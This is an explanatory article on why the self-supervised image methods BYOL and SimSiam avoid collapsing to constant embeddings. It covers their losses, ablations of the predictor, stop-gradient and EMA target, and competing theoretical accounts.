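# Why BYOL and SimSiam avoid collapse although their losses reward it

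## What are BYOL and SimSiam, and why does a constant output minimize their loss?

BYOL and SimSiam train a neural network to turn images into useful vectors without human labels. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020) introduced BYOL, and *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) later introduced SimSiam, a simpler method of the same kind. Both methods give the network two altered copies of the same image and train it to produce matching outputs.

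A network can succeed at this trivially by returning the same vector for every photograph. The vectors then always match, but they carry no information about the photographs. Such a network has the lowest possible loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. Yet standard training runs of BYOL and SimSiam produce vectors good enough to sort photographs into a thousand categories.

### Learning from two views

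Both methods are forms of self-supervised learning. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) describes this as inventing a target for each unlabeled image, then using ordinary supervised learning to predict it. An early example rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle. In BYOL and SimSiam, the target for one copy of an image comes from the network's own output for another copy.

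Each randomly altered copy is a *view*. To make one, BYOL's pipeline cuts out a random patch, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, sometimes flips it left to right, shifts its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, sometimes removes the color, and then blurs or solarizes the result. None of this changes what the picture shows, since a car facing left is still a car. Training the network to produce matching outputs for two views of the same picture is meant to make it discard differences in framing and color and keep the content. The network's output vector for an input is that input's *embedding*.

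### One image through SimSiam

SimSiam draws two views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of an image, such as a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Both views pass through the same encoder $f$. (Networks that share weights are called "Siamese", hence the name.) The encoder is a large image network, here the standard ResNet-50, followed by a three-layer network called the *projector*. The encoder outputs two embeddings, $z_1 = f(x_1)$ and $z_2 = f(x_2)$, each a list of 2,048 numbers.

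On the first branch only, $z_1$ goes through one more small network, the *predictor* $h$. It has two layers and a narrow middle of 512 units, and its output $p_1 = h(z_1)$ is a guess at $z_2$. SimSiam scores the guess by negative cosine similarity:

$$D(p_1, z_2) = -\frac{p_1}{\|p_1\|}\cdot\frac{z_2}{\|z_2\|}$$

Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the angle between the two vectors. The score is $-1$ when they point in the same direction, $0$ when they are at right angles, and $+1$ when they point in opposite directions.

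Ordinary training would then compute how the score changes with each weight and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Because $z_2$ comes from the same encoder as $p_1$, changing the weights moves both, so the full derivative has one part that draws the guess toward the target and another that draws the target toward the guess. SimSiam removes the second part with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat $z_2$ as a constant when computing the update, although it depends on the weights. The stop-gradient changes the update but not the value of the score, so the loss has the same lowest points with or without it.

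Finally the two views swap roles, and the loss for the photograph is the average:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}D(h(z_1), \mathrm{sg}(z_2)) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(h(z_2), \mathrm{sg}(z_1))$$

where sg marks the stop-gradient. This is the *symmetrized* loss. Chen and He averaged it over batches of 512 images by default. After training, the predictor and the projector have done their work; later tasks use the ResNet alone.

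### What BYOL does differently

BYOL grew out of a surprising experimental result. Grill and colleagues took a network with random weights and found that a simple classifier trained on its embeddings labeled only 1.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They then trained a second network to predict the first one's outputs, and a classifier trained on the second network's embeddings reached 18.8%. This suggested using the improved network as the next target and repeating the process.

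BYOL carries this out continuously, with two networks instead of one. The *online* network, with weights $\theta$, has an encoder, a projector and a predictor. The *target* network, with weights $\xi$, has the same encoder and projector but no predictor. Gradient steps change $\theta$ only, so the stop-gradient is still there. After each step the target follows by the rule

$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$$

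which makes $\xi$ an exponential moving average of the online weights. This slowly moving copy is the *EMA target*. The decay rate $\tau$ starts at 0.996, so that the target takes in 0.4% of the online weights per step and about half of an old target survives after 170 steps. Over the run $\tau$ rises along a cosine curve to 1, where the target stands still. Chen and He describe SimSiam as "BYOL without the momentum encoder", momentum encoder being another name for the EMA target.

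BYOL's loss looks different but measures the same thing. It is the squared distance between the prediction $q$ and the target embedding $z'$ after both have been scaled to length one, and it reduces to a cosine:

$$\left\|\frac{q}{\|q\|} - \frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(q, z')$$

BYOL adds the losses from the two directions, while SimSiam averages them. BYOL's loss therefore equals four plus four times SimSiam's when both are computed on the same outputs, so the same outputs minimize both.

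### Why a constant is a perfect answer

Suppose the encoder gives every view the same nonzero vector $c$, and the predictor maps $c$ to itself. Then:

- In SimSiam, $D(c, c) = -(c \cdot c)/\|c\|^2 = -1$ in both halves of the loss, so $L = -1$. No cosine exceeds 1, so no choice of weights does better.
- In BYOL, with online and target encoders both at $c$, each squared distance is $\|c/\|c\| - c/\|c\|\|^2 = 0$. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so 0 is the minimum.

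A constant output minimizes the loss for any dataset and any choice of views. The network can produce one by setting the weights of its last layer to zero and keeping the biases. The loss would not move a network out of this state, because the gradient is zero at a minimum. BYOL's averaging step would not either, because averaging two identical sets of parameters leaves them unchanged. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that BYOL's dynamics "still admit undesirable equilibria".

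An encoder that gave both views of each photograph the same vector, and different photographs different vectors, would also score $-1$ with a predictor that copies its input. The loss is the same for this ideal encoder as for the useless constant one. The constant is worrying because it is much easier to reach. One view of the dog may show an ear and the other mostly grass, and the network would have to connect the two to match them perfectly while still telling this photograph from all others. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss fell quickly to $-1$ and the outputs became constant.

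This outcome, in which every input receives the same embedding, is called *complete collapse*. In *dimensional collapse*, a milder failure, embeddings differ but vary in only a few of the available directions. An example with four photographs, each embedded as three numbers, shows the difference.

| | Dog | Car | Tree | Boat | Variance of each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 |
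| Dimensional collapse | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 |
| Complete collapse | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the third number has zero variance. The direction with zero variance doesn't have to match one of the coordinates. If two photographs were at (1, 1, 1) and two at (−1, −1, −1), every number would have variance 1, but all the embeddings would lie on a single line. If both views of each photograph receive the vector shown and the predictor copies its input, all three rows of the table have a SimSiam loss of exactly $-1$. Researchers use the word "collapse" without a qualifier in different ways. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a video encoder, applies it to any set of embeddings with zero variance along some direction, which includes both the second and third rows.

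### How contrastive methods exclude the constant

Before BYOL, the leading methods dealt with constants by bringing in other images. A *contrastive* method pulls two views of one photograph together (a positive pair) and pushes views of different photographs apart (negative pairs). SimCLR, the contrastive method that Grill and colleagues used as their main comparison, works on a batch of $B$ photographs with two views each. Every view has one true partner among the $2B-1$ others, and the loss is low if the partner is much more similar to it than the rest are. In symbols, with $s$ for cosine similarity, $i'$ for the partner of view $i$ and a "temperature" $\alpha$ that sets how sharply differences count:

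$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{\exp(s(i,i')/\alpha)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(s(i,k)/\alpha)}$$

If the embedding is constant, all similarities equal 1, the fraction becomes $1/(2B-1)$, and the loss is $\ln(2B-1)$, the same as for assigning equal probability to every candidate. With 256 photographs in the batch, that is 6.24. If partners matched perfectly and different photographs had embeddings at right angles, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 would be about 0.02. A constant embedding is therefore a poor solution under this loss, and gradient descent can lower the loss by moving away from it.

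Grill and colleagues write SimCLR and BYOL as versions of one formula, in which a coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the term that compares different photographs. SimCLR has $\beta = 1$, while BYOL uses a predictor and an EMA target and sets $\beta = 0$, which removes the explicit penalty on constant outputs.

Researchers had practical reasons to remove negative pairs. These pairs are informative only if some of them are hard to tell from the true partner, so contrastive methods need large batches or a stored bank of past embeddings. SimCLR's accuracy fell quickly as Grill and colleagues shrank the batch, whereas BYOL's held steady from 4,096 images down to 256. BYOL also depended less on the choice of alterations. With random crops alone, it lost 13.1 percentage points of accuracy, while SimCLR lost 27.6.

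### How well the embeddings worked

Most accuracies in this literature come from *linear evaluation*. Researchers freeze the trained encoder, fit a linear classifier to its embeddings using labels, and test the classifier on new images. Because the classifier is simple and the encoder stays fixed, a high score means the embeddings already separated the categories.

The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. If the frozen embeddings have collapsed completely, the classifier receives the same vector for every photograph and gives the same answer each time, so its accuracy is 0.1%, the chance level. But Chen and He point out that a run whose loss diverges may also end at 0.1%, so they check the loss and the spread of the outputs before calling a failure a collapse.

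In 2020, BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy with a ResNet-50 and no negative pairs, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR on the same network and 73.0% for the best earlier self-supervised method. A ResNet-50 trained with all the labels reached 76.5% in the baseline used in the SimCLR paper and 78.9% in a stronger one. BYOL had therefore overtaken methods designed to rule out constant outputs, and come within a few points of training with labels, even though a constant output would minimize its loss. SimSiam, which also has no EMA target, then reached 67.7% after 100 passes through the data, a tenth as many as in BYOL's main run. Grill and colleagues, who introduced BYOL, offered a hypothesis about why it did not collapse, but no proof.

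*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.2% on linear evaluation from a shortened run, compared with BYOL's 74.3%, though it used a newer kind of network and more than a billion curated images. Newer models still use an EMA target. DINOv3 trains its image encoder against one, alongside other safeguards such as a term that spreads embeddings apart, and *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026) applies the same method to electron microscopy. For video, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) and *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) combine an EMA target with a predictor and a stop-gradient to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip.

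Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), including the video version, V-JEPA, reuse parts of BYOL and raise the same puzzle about why they avoid collapse. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) objects that using the training procedure to prevent collapse when the objective permits it "looks like a hack". *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) replaces the EMA target with a frozen network that was first trained to reconstruct pixels. Kuhn and colleagues go further, removing the predictor, the stop-gradient and the EMA target, and adding a term to the loss to rule out a constant output. They object that the older methods come with no analytical guarantee against collapse.

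## Which components does training need to avoid collapse?

BYOL adds a predictor, a stop-gradient and an EMA target to a plain pair of matching networks. SimSiam adds only the predictor and the stop-gradient. To find out which of these parts prevent collapse to a constant output, researchers run ablations, in which they remove one part, train a new network with everything else unchanged, and test its embeddings.

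The original ablations of SimSiam and BYOL both used ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and linear evaluation, but their training schedules differed, so each ablation needs to be compared with its own baseline. Chen and He trained each version of SimSiam for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the complete method reached 67.7% accuracy. Grill and colleagues trained each version of BYOL for 300 epochs in batches of 4,096 images and averaged the results of three runs. Their complete method reached 72.5%.

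### Taking parts out of SimSiam

Without the stop-gradient, SimSiam's loss dropped to −1 and its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 0.1%. To confirm that the outputs had become constant, Chen and He scaled every embedding to length one and measured the standard deviation of each of its 2,048 numbers across images. If the embeddings were scattered evenly in all directions, this would be about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$. It stayed near that value with the stop-gradient and fell to zero without it. Both versions had the same predictor and batch normalization, so those two components can't prevent collapse without the stop-gradient.

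Removing the predictor and keeping the stop-gradient also gave 0.1%, again through collapse. Chen and He then tried a predictor with fixed random weights. It scored 1.5%, this time because the loss stayed high and training did not converge. The predictor has to adapt as the embeddings change, and the encoder cannot solve the matching task with a frozen one. The result improved slightly, to 68.1%, when Chen and He kept the predictor's learning rate constant instead of decaying it with the encoder's.

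### BYOL and the target that never moves

BYOL scored 0.2% without its predictor, even though it kept the EMA target, so a slowly moving target is not enough by itself to prevent collapse. Grill and colleagues point out that this version closely resembles Mean Teacher, an earlier method that trains a network to agree with a moving average of itself. Mean Teacher also uses some labeled images, and the labels keep the network from giving every image the same output.

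"Bootstrap Your Own Latent" also varied how quickly the target network follows the online network. The decay rate in these runs started at 0.99, and starting it at 0.9 or 0.999 instead lowered accuracy by only a few points, to 68.4% and 69.8%. Accuracy fell to 0.3% with a rate of 0, which copies the online weights into the target after every step, and to 18.8% with a rate of 1, which keeps the target at its random starting weights.

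BYOL grew out of that last run. When the target is frozen, collapse leaves a large error, because the target's outputs differ from image to image and the trained network cannot make them more alike. To reduce the error, the trained network has to pick out information that two views of an image share. This probably explains how it can end up with more useful embeddings than the network it imitates.

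BYOL keeps updating its target network because a frozen random target never improves. But these updates make the target depend on the trained weights, so the two networks can drift together toward a constant output.

*Rethinking JEPA* avoids that danger in video by freezing its pixel-trained target. Its encoders beat V-JEPA 2, which has an EMA target, by an average of 2.3% over six benchmarks when both were trained on the same videos for the same total number of steps. Here too the trained networks outperformed their targets, and even small, mediocre targets produced strong encoders.

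### Does training need an EMA target?

BYOL failed when the target copied the online weights at every step, yet SimSiam does this by design and avoids collapse. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that the EMA procedure reduces to SimSiam's stop-gradient procedure when the decay rate is zero and both networks start from the same weights. The contradiction must therefore come from the training settings or from how the papers report the runs.

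Some of the discrepancy comes from the reporting. The main text of Grill and colleagues gives 0.3% accuracy for an instantly copied target with a stop-gradient. Their appendix gives 5.5% for that setting, and 0.3% only when gradients also flow into the target. In another set of runs in the appendix, the stop-gradient version scored 3.2%, with almost six points between the best and worst runs. In their conference slides, Grill and colleagues write that this version "barely learns", and they use "collapse" only for the version without a predictor. The appendix and the slides agree, so 5.5% is probably the right figure. That accuracy is very poor, but it is 55 times the chance level, and a constant embedding could not reach it.

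The rest comes from the predictor's learning rate. Grill and colleagues kept the instant copying and multiplied that one rate:

| Predictor's learning rate, relative to the rest of the network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 0.01 | 5.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 |

Making the predictor learn about ten times faster brings BYOL without an EMA target back to roughly 66.5% accuracy, six points below the complete method. This depends on the predictor learning faster than the projector, which supplies its input. When Grill and colleagues sped up both by a factor of ten, accuracy fell to 8.3%. They suggest that the predictor must stay close to optimal for the current embeddings, and that a slow target helps by giving it time to catch up.

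This doesn't fully explain SimSiam, whose predictor followed the same learning-rate schedule as its encoder in the 67.7% run. The two methods also differ in optimizer, layer sizes and batch size. SimSiam still reached 64.0% with batches of 4,096, so batch size doesn't explain it. Neither paper identifies which of the other differences matters.

Later experiments support the view that BYOL can work without the EMA target but that the target improves accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, trained BYOL with a smaller ResNet-18 on STL-10, a dataset with ten categories. Removing the EMA target lowered accuracy from 74.51% to 72.85% with a linear predictor, and from 78.85% to 65.98% with the usual two-layer predictor. The EMA target can also make a predictor work that would otherwise fail. When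 they restricted the linear predictor to a symmetric matrix (one that equals its own transpose), BYOL scored 75.09% with an EMA target and 36.62% without. On ImageNet, SimSiam scored 0.1% with the same restriction and 68.1% with an unrestricted linear predictor.

In a newer architecture the loss was larger. I-JEPA, the image version of JEPA, predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, trained it on 100 of ImageNet's categories, where chance is 1%. They also measured effective rank, a smooth count of the directions in which the embeddings vary:

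| I-JEPA version | Accuracy (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.1 | 187 |
| No EMA target | 21.3 | 35 |
| No EMA target, no stop-gradient | 1.3 | 8 |

When Giakoumoglou and colleagues removed the EMA target from I-JEPA, its representations lost most of their directions but still differed between many images, which is dimensional rather than complete collapse. Performance fell to chance only when they also removed the stop-gradient. They did not test a faster-learning predictor without the EMA target, so we don't know whether I-JEPA could recover as BYOL did.

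### Why a stop-gradient does nothing without a predictor

SimSiam collapsed without its predictor even though the stop-gradient was still there. For the symmetrized loss, a short calculation explains why.

With no predictor, the network compares $z_1$ and $z_2$ directly. Changing the weights changes the score $D(z_1, z_2)$ by two routes. Let $g_1$ be the part of the gradient that passes through $z_1$, and $g_2$ the part that passes through $z_2$. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of its arguments, so without a stop-gradient the loss and its gradient are

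$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}D(z_1, z_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(z_2, z_1) = D(z_1, z_2), \qquad \nabla L = g_1 + g_2$$

With the stop-gradient, the term $\tfrac{1}{2}D(z_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2))$ contributes only $\tfrac{1}{2}g_1$, because $z_2$ counts as a constant. The swapped term $\tfrac{1}{2}D(z_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1))$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}g_2$. The total is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{sg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 + g_2)$$

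Without SimSiam's predictor, stop-gradient halves the gradient of the symmetrized loss but doesn't change its direction. Each term blocks the gradient through one view's branch, but the term with the views swapped lets it through. Training then follows the ordinary gradient of a loss that a constant output minimizes, with smaller steps.

Chen and He note that the calculation holds only for the symmetrized loss, but they saw the one-sided version, $D(z_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2))$ alone, fail without a predictor too. This is because SimSiam draws both views in the same way, so over many pairs of views $g_1$ and $g_2$ have the same average, and $g_1$ averages half of the full gradient.

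Adding a predictor breaks the equivalence. The stop-gradient in $D(h(z_1), \mathrm{sg}(z_2))$ blocks the gradient that would reach $z_2$ as a target. The swapped term, $D(h(z_2), \mathrm{sg}(z_1))$, does send a gradient to $z_2$, but it passes through the predictor, so it differs from the blocked gradient unless the predictor is the identity function.

### Both parts present, in the wrong place

*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept both the predictor and the stop-gradient but changed their positions. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, ordinary SimSiam reached 66.62% accuracy, compared with 1% for chance.

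In one version, which they call *Mirror SimSiam*, the stop-gradient sits on the predictor's input instead of on the target:

$$L_{\mathrm{mirror}} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(z_1, h(\mathrm{sg}(z_2))) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(z_2, h(\mathrm{sg}(z_1)))$$

In SimSiam, the encoder receives its gradient only through the predictor. Mirror SimSiam instead sends the encoder's gradient only through the branch without the predictor, so training moves the embeddings toward the predictor's guesses. The predictor still learns to guess one embedding from the other. Mirror SimSiam scored 1%, and Zhang and colleagues class it as a collapse, although the run ended early when the loss returned an invalid number.

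Without the stop-gradient, SimSiam's encoder receives the sum of two gradients, one through the prediction and one through the target. The stop-gradient removes the one through the target, which leads to collapse when used alone. The stop-gradient is therefore needed specifically to block the gradient that moves the target toward the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also put the same predictor on both branches, keeping the stop-gradient on the target, and accuracy was again 1%. The algebra above covers the simplest form of this design. If both embeddings pass through $h$, then $h$ is the last stage of a longer encoder that has no predictor. Training also collapsed when Zhang and colleagues gave the predictor its own loss, and when they updated the predictor and encoder in turn.

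The predictor can be very simple if it is in the right place. BYOL with a linear predictor reached 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet, one point below the default. Zhang and colleagues tested a predictor that only adds one learned vector, the same for every image, to the normalized embedding. It reached 49.82% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.9% for the standard predictor in that set of runs. Chen and He removed the predictor, used a running average of each image's past embeddings as the target, and reached 55.0% on ImageNet.

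### Necessary for which loss?

All of these failures occurred under losses that a constant output minimizes. When Grill and colleagues added negative pairs, every combination of predictor, stop-gradient and EMA target that they tried scored between 69.0% and 70.9%. An anti-collapse term in the loss has a similar effect. *LeJEPA* (2025) uses one and trains with neither a predictor nor a separate target network, though an averaged target still slightly improves its vision transformers. *Laya* (2026) applies the same term to recordings of brain activity. In its longer run, removing the stop-gradient seriously reduced quality, lowering the mean score on clinical tasks from 0.597 to 0.466, but did not cause collapse.

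In the table below, "necessary" means that training in the listed setting failed without that component. All rows concern losses with neither negative pairs nor an anti-collapse term.

| Part | Setting | Accuracy with and without it (%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | SimSiam, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Chen and He) | 67.7, 0.1 | Necessary |
| Stop-gradient on the target, not on the predictor's input | SimSiam, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (Zhang and colleagues) | 66.62, 1 | Necessary |
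| Predictor | SimSiam, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Chen and He) | 67.7, 0.1 | Necessary, unless targets are running averages for each image |
| Predictor | BYOL, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Grill and colleagues) | 72.5, 0.2 | Necessary |
| Predictor on one branch only | SimSiam, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (Zhang and colleagues) | 66.62, 1 | Necessary |
| Training the predictor | SimSiam, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Chen and He) | 67.7, 1.5 | Necessary for convergence |
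| Nonlinear predictor | BYOL, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Grill and colleagues) | 72.5, 71.5 | Helps slightly |
| EMA target, default predictor learning rate | BYOL, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Grill and colleagues) | 72.5, 5.5 (0.3 in the main text) | Necessary |
| EMA target, predictor learning ten times faster | BYOL, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Grill and colleagues) | 72.5, 66.6 | Helps |
| EMA target, linear predictor | BYOL, STL-10, ResNet-18 (Tian and colleagues) | 74.51, 72.85 | Helps slightly |
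| EMA target | I-JEPA, 100 ImageNet categories, vision transformer (Giakoumoglou and colleagues) | 61.1, 21.3 | Helps greatly |

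## Is stop-gradient a form of alternating optimization?

SimSiam collapses without the stop-gradient, yet ignoring part of a gradient is an odd way to minimize a loss. Chen and He hypothesized that training is actually solving a different problem with two sets of unknowns: the network's weights and a separate target vector for each image. Under this hypothesis, training improves the weights while the targets stay fixed, then updates the targets. The targets are constants during a weight update, so no gradient should flow through them.

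### From two sets of unknowns to SimSiam

The derivation starts without a predictor. Let $F_\theta$ be the encoder with weights $\theta$, let $T$ be a random alteration, so that $T(x)$ is a view of image $x$, and let $\eta_x$ be the target for that image. The loss is

$$L(\theta, \eta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[\|F_\theta(T(x)) - \eta_x\|^2\right]$$

Each image has its own target, a list of numbers that can take any values and need not come from a network. Chen and He use squared distance instead of the cosine because it is easier to analyze.

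One way to minimize such a loss is to alternate between finding the best weights for the current targets and finding the best targets for the current weights. The clustering algorithm k-means does this by repeatedly assigning each data point to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the mean of its points. In Chen and He's analogy, the encoder's weights correspond to the centers, and $\eta_x$ to the assignment of image $x$.

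Finding the best targets is easy. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so each target should be the average embedding of its image over all possible views:

$$\eta_x \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[F_{\theta}(T(x))\right]$$

No such formula exists for the best weights, so they have to be found by gradient descent, with the stop-gradient holding the targets constant.

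Two shortcuts then lead to SimSiam. Averaging over all views is too expensive, so Chen and He replace the average with the embedding of one random view, $F_{\theta^t}(T'(x))$, where $\theta^t$ are the current weights. The problem for the weights becomes

$$\theta^{t+1} \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[\|F_\theta(T(x)) - F_{\theta^t}(T'(x))\|^2\right]$$

Instead of fully optimizing the encoder against fixed targets, one can take a single gradient step and then refresh the targets. The encoder then embeds two views of an image and receives a gradient through only one of them, which is SimSiam without its predictor.

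On this account, the predictor makes up for the missing average. If $h$ minimizes the expected squared distance between $h(z_1)$ and $z_2$, its output is the expected value of $z_2$, which Chen and He equate with the average embedding of the image's views. They suggest that the predictor can learn this average because it is trained on many different views over the epochs. In the same scheme, BYOL's EMA is a smoother way to update the targets.

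### Holding the targets still

If SimSiam alternates after every gradient step, it should also work with longer intervals. Chen and He computed the targets for the next $k$ steps in advance, stored them, trained the network on them, and then computed a new set. With ImageNet and 100 epochs of training, every interval worked:

| Steps between refreshes | 1 (SimSiam) | 10 | 100 | One epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
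| Accuracy (%) | 68.1 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 67.0 |

SimSiam therefore doesn't need targets that follow the encoder step by step. But the experiment is a limited test of alternating optimization. All four runs kept the predictor, so they didn't test alternation alone. Even in the longest run, the network trained on each image only about once before its target changed, which is far too little to solve for the weights. The experiment resembles BYOL with a target network that stays fixed for a while and is then reset to the current weights.

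Chen and He tested the predictor's role by removing it and giving each image a running average as its target:

$$\eta_x \leftarrow 0.8\,\eta_x + 0.2\,F_{\theta}(T'(x))$$

This version reached 55.0% accuracy instead of collapsing. "Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning" presents the result as support for the idea that the predictor approximates an average over views.

Other comparisons are consistent with the hypothesis but test it only weakly. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 64.8% with the one-sided loss and recovered to 67.3% when Chen and He drew two pairs of views per image, which fits the idea that the symmetrized loss merely samples views more densely. They also tested the stop-gradient in other methods. SwAV alternates by design, since it groups embeddings into clusters and then predicts the cluster assignments, and its training diverged without a stop-gradient. Adding both a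 predictor and a stop-gradient to SimCLR did not improve its accuracy, which went from 66.5% to 66.0%. But SimCLR's negative pairs already exclude constant outputs, so almost any account of the two components would predict no improvement.

### The alternating problem has constant solutions too

Like SimSiam's loss, the two-variable loss is lowest when all embeddings and targets are equal, and neither of the alternating steps would undo this collapse. Chen and He acknowledge that their hypothesis "does not explain why collapsing is prevented".

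Alternation can even lead to a constant from a good starting point. Take two photographs, a dog and a sheep, each on a lawn. Suppose that one crop in five shows nothing but grass, and that these crops look the same in both photographs. Let the embeddings be single numbers, with a target of 1 for the dog and −1 for the sheep, and let the network be flexible enough to find the best output for every crop. It outputs 1 for crops that show the dog, −1 for crops that show the sheep, and 0 for grass, halfway between the two targets. Averaging over crops then gives a new target for the dog of

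$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$$

and −0.8 for the sheep. Each round shrinks the gap by a fifth, and after ten rounds about a tenth of it remains. Scaling vectors to length one does not generally prevent this. Two targets that start at right angles are 73 degrees apart after one round and about 10 degrees apart after ten. If the photographs had no crops in common, the network could match the targets exactly, and they would never change. Solved exactly, the alternating problem either merges images whose views overlap or leaves the initial targets as they were. It doesn't produce better embeddings, so whatever SimSiam learns must come from something the idealized problem leaves out.

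Chen and He offer a tentative explanation for why training avoids collapse. A randomly initialized network is unlikely to give every image the same output, so the first targets differ. The method never computes a gradient with respect to all the targets jointly, which may make it hard for them to reach a common value.

However, both points also hold for SimSiam without a predictor, which starts from the same kind of random network, has the same stop-gradient, and still collapses. The start and the path may well matter, but this argument doesn't identify what makes the path with a predictor different.

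### Does the predictor really supply an average?

Zhang and colleagues object that the averaging account puts the predictor on the wrong branch. In the alternating problem, the average belongs to the target, which receives no gradient, whereas SimSiam's predictor sits on the other branch, between the encoder and the loss. They argue that the running-average experiment is therefore closer to Mirror SimSiam, the reversed arrangement that scored 1% on CIFAR-100, than to SimSiam.

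If the predictor only supplies a missing average, computing a good average directly should make the predictor unnecessary. To test this, they took ten views of each image, embedded them all with the current encoder, and trained the first embedding to match the mean of the other nine, with a stop-gradient on the mean and no predictor. They repeated the test with 25 views.

| Target, without a predictor (CIFAR-100) | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation of outputs |
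|---|---|---|
| Running average for each image | 46.57 | 0.0108 |
| Average within the batch, 10 views | 1 | 0 |
| Average within the batch, 25 views | 1 | 0 |

Both versions with a fresh average collapsed completely. Letting gradients flow through more of the views did not help.

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. For a fixed target $\eta$, the gradient of $\|F - \eta\|^2$ with respect to the output $F$ is $2(F - \eta)$, which is linear in $\eta$. Averaged over random target views, the gradient is therefore

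$$\mathbb{E}_{T'}\left[2\left(F - F_{\theta^t}(T'(x))\right)\right] = 2\left(F - \mathbb{E}_{T'}\left[F_{\theta^t}(T'(x))\right]\right)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient toward the average target. Using one view instead of the average makes each update noisier but does not change its expected direction. (With the cosine loss, the same is true of targets scaled to length one, up to a scale factor for each image.) Over many steps, the updates already account for the average, so the predictor does not need to restore it.

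The running average, like a fresh average, averages over views, but it also averages over older versions of the encoder. Each image comes up once per epoch, so a target with a weight of 0.8 on its past covers roughly the last five epochs. Since averaging over views alone did not prevent collapse, the age of the targets is the more likely reason the running average worked. The targets could only drift slowly toward a common value, much as a frozen target network cannot drift at all. However, no experiment here shows whether the slow drift prevented collapse or only delayed it, and the outputs in Zhang and colleagues' run had only about half the spread of evenly scattered embeddings.

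Zhang and colleagues also trained an inverse predictor to recover an embedding from the predictor's output, and used its reconstructions as targets. Training worked, with slightly lower accuracy. They argue that this could not happen if the predictor returned an average, because the input view can't be identified from an average. This is weaker evidence than the batch-averaging test. If the encoder already gives the views of an image very similar embeddings, their average is close to each of them, and the inverse predictor could do well by returning something near that average.

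Less noisy targets can still improve the embeddings. *On the Importance of Asymmetry for Siamese Representation Learning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a contrastive method, where negative pairs already guard against collapse. Adding small crops, which make embeddings more variable, to the trained branch raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.8% to 69.9%, while adding them to the target branch lowered it to 57.1%. A predictor that smoothed out differences between views might similarly help accuracy, but that benefit would be separate from preventing collapse.

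### A version with a missing term

Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, revived the alternating reading but accepted the criticism of the averaging account. They start from mutual information, a measure of how much the embedding of one view reveals about the embedding of another. It is hard to compute, so they use a lower bound. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the bound is

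$$I \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}\left[s(z_A, z_B)\right] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\left[e^{s(z_A, z_B)}\right]$$

The first term, called the joint term, rewards agreement between views of the same image. The second, called the marginal term, penalizes similarity between independently drawn embeddings, which mostly come from different images. If every embedding is the same, all similarities are 1 and the bound is $1 - \ln e = 0$. If views of the same image match and embeddings of different images are at right angles, the bound is close to $1 - \ln 1 = 1$, so a constant output is a poor solution to this problem.

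Sabby and colleagues maximize the bound by updating one encoder while freezing the other, then swapping. They describe BYOL and SimSiam as a relaxed form of this procedure. Both methods keep only the joint term, and they use their usual target updates instead of optimizing the target encoder in its turn.

The procedure resembles expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities (the E-step) and refitting a model to those estimates (the M-step). But the correspondence is loose enough that researchers assign the steps differently. Sabby and colleagues call updating the online encoder the E-step and refreshing the target the M-step. *ExGRG* (2024), a paper on learning from graphs, treats the predictor as assigning the targets and calls this the E-step, with the encoder's update as the M-step.

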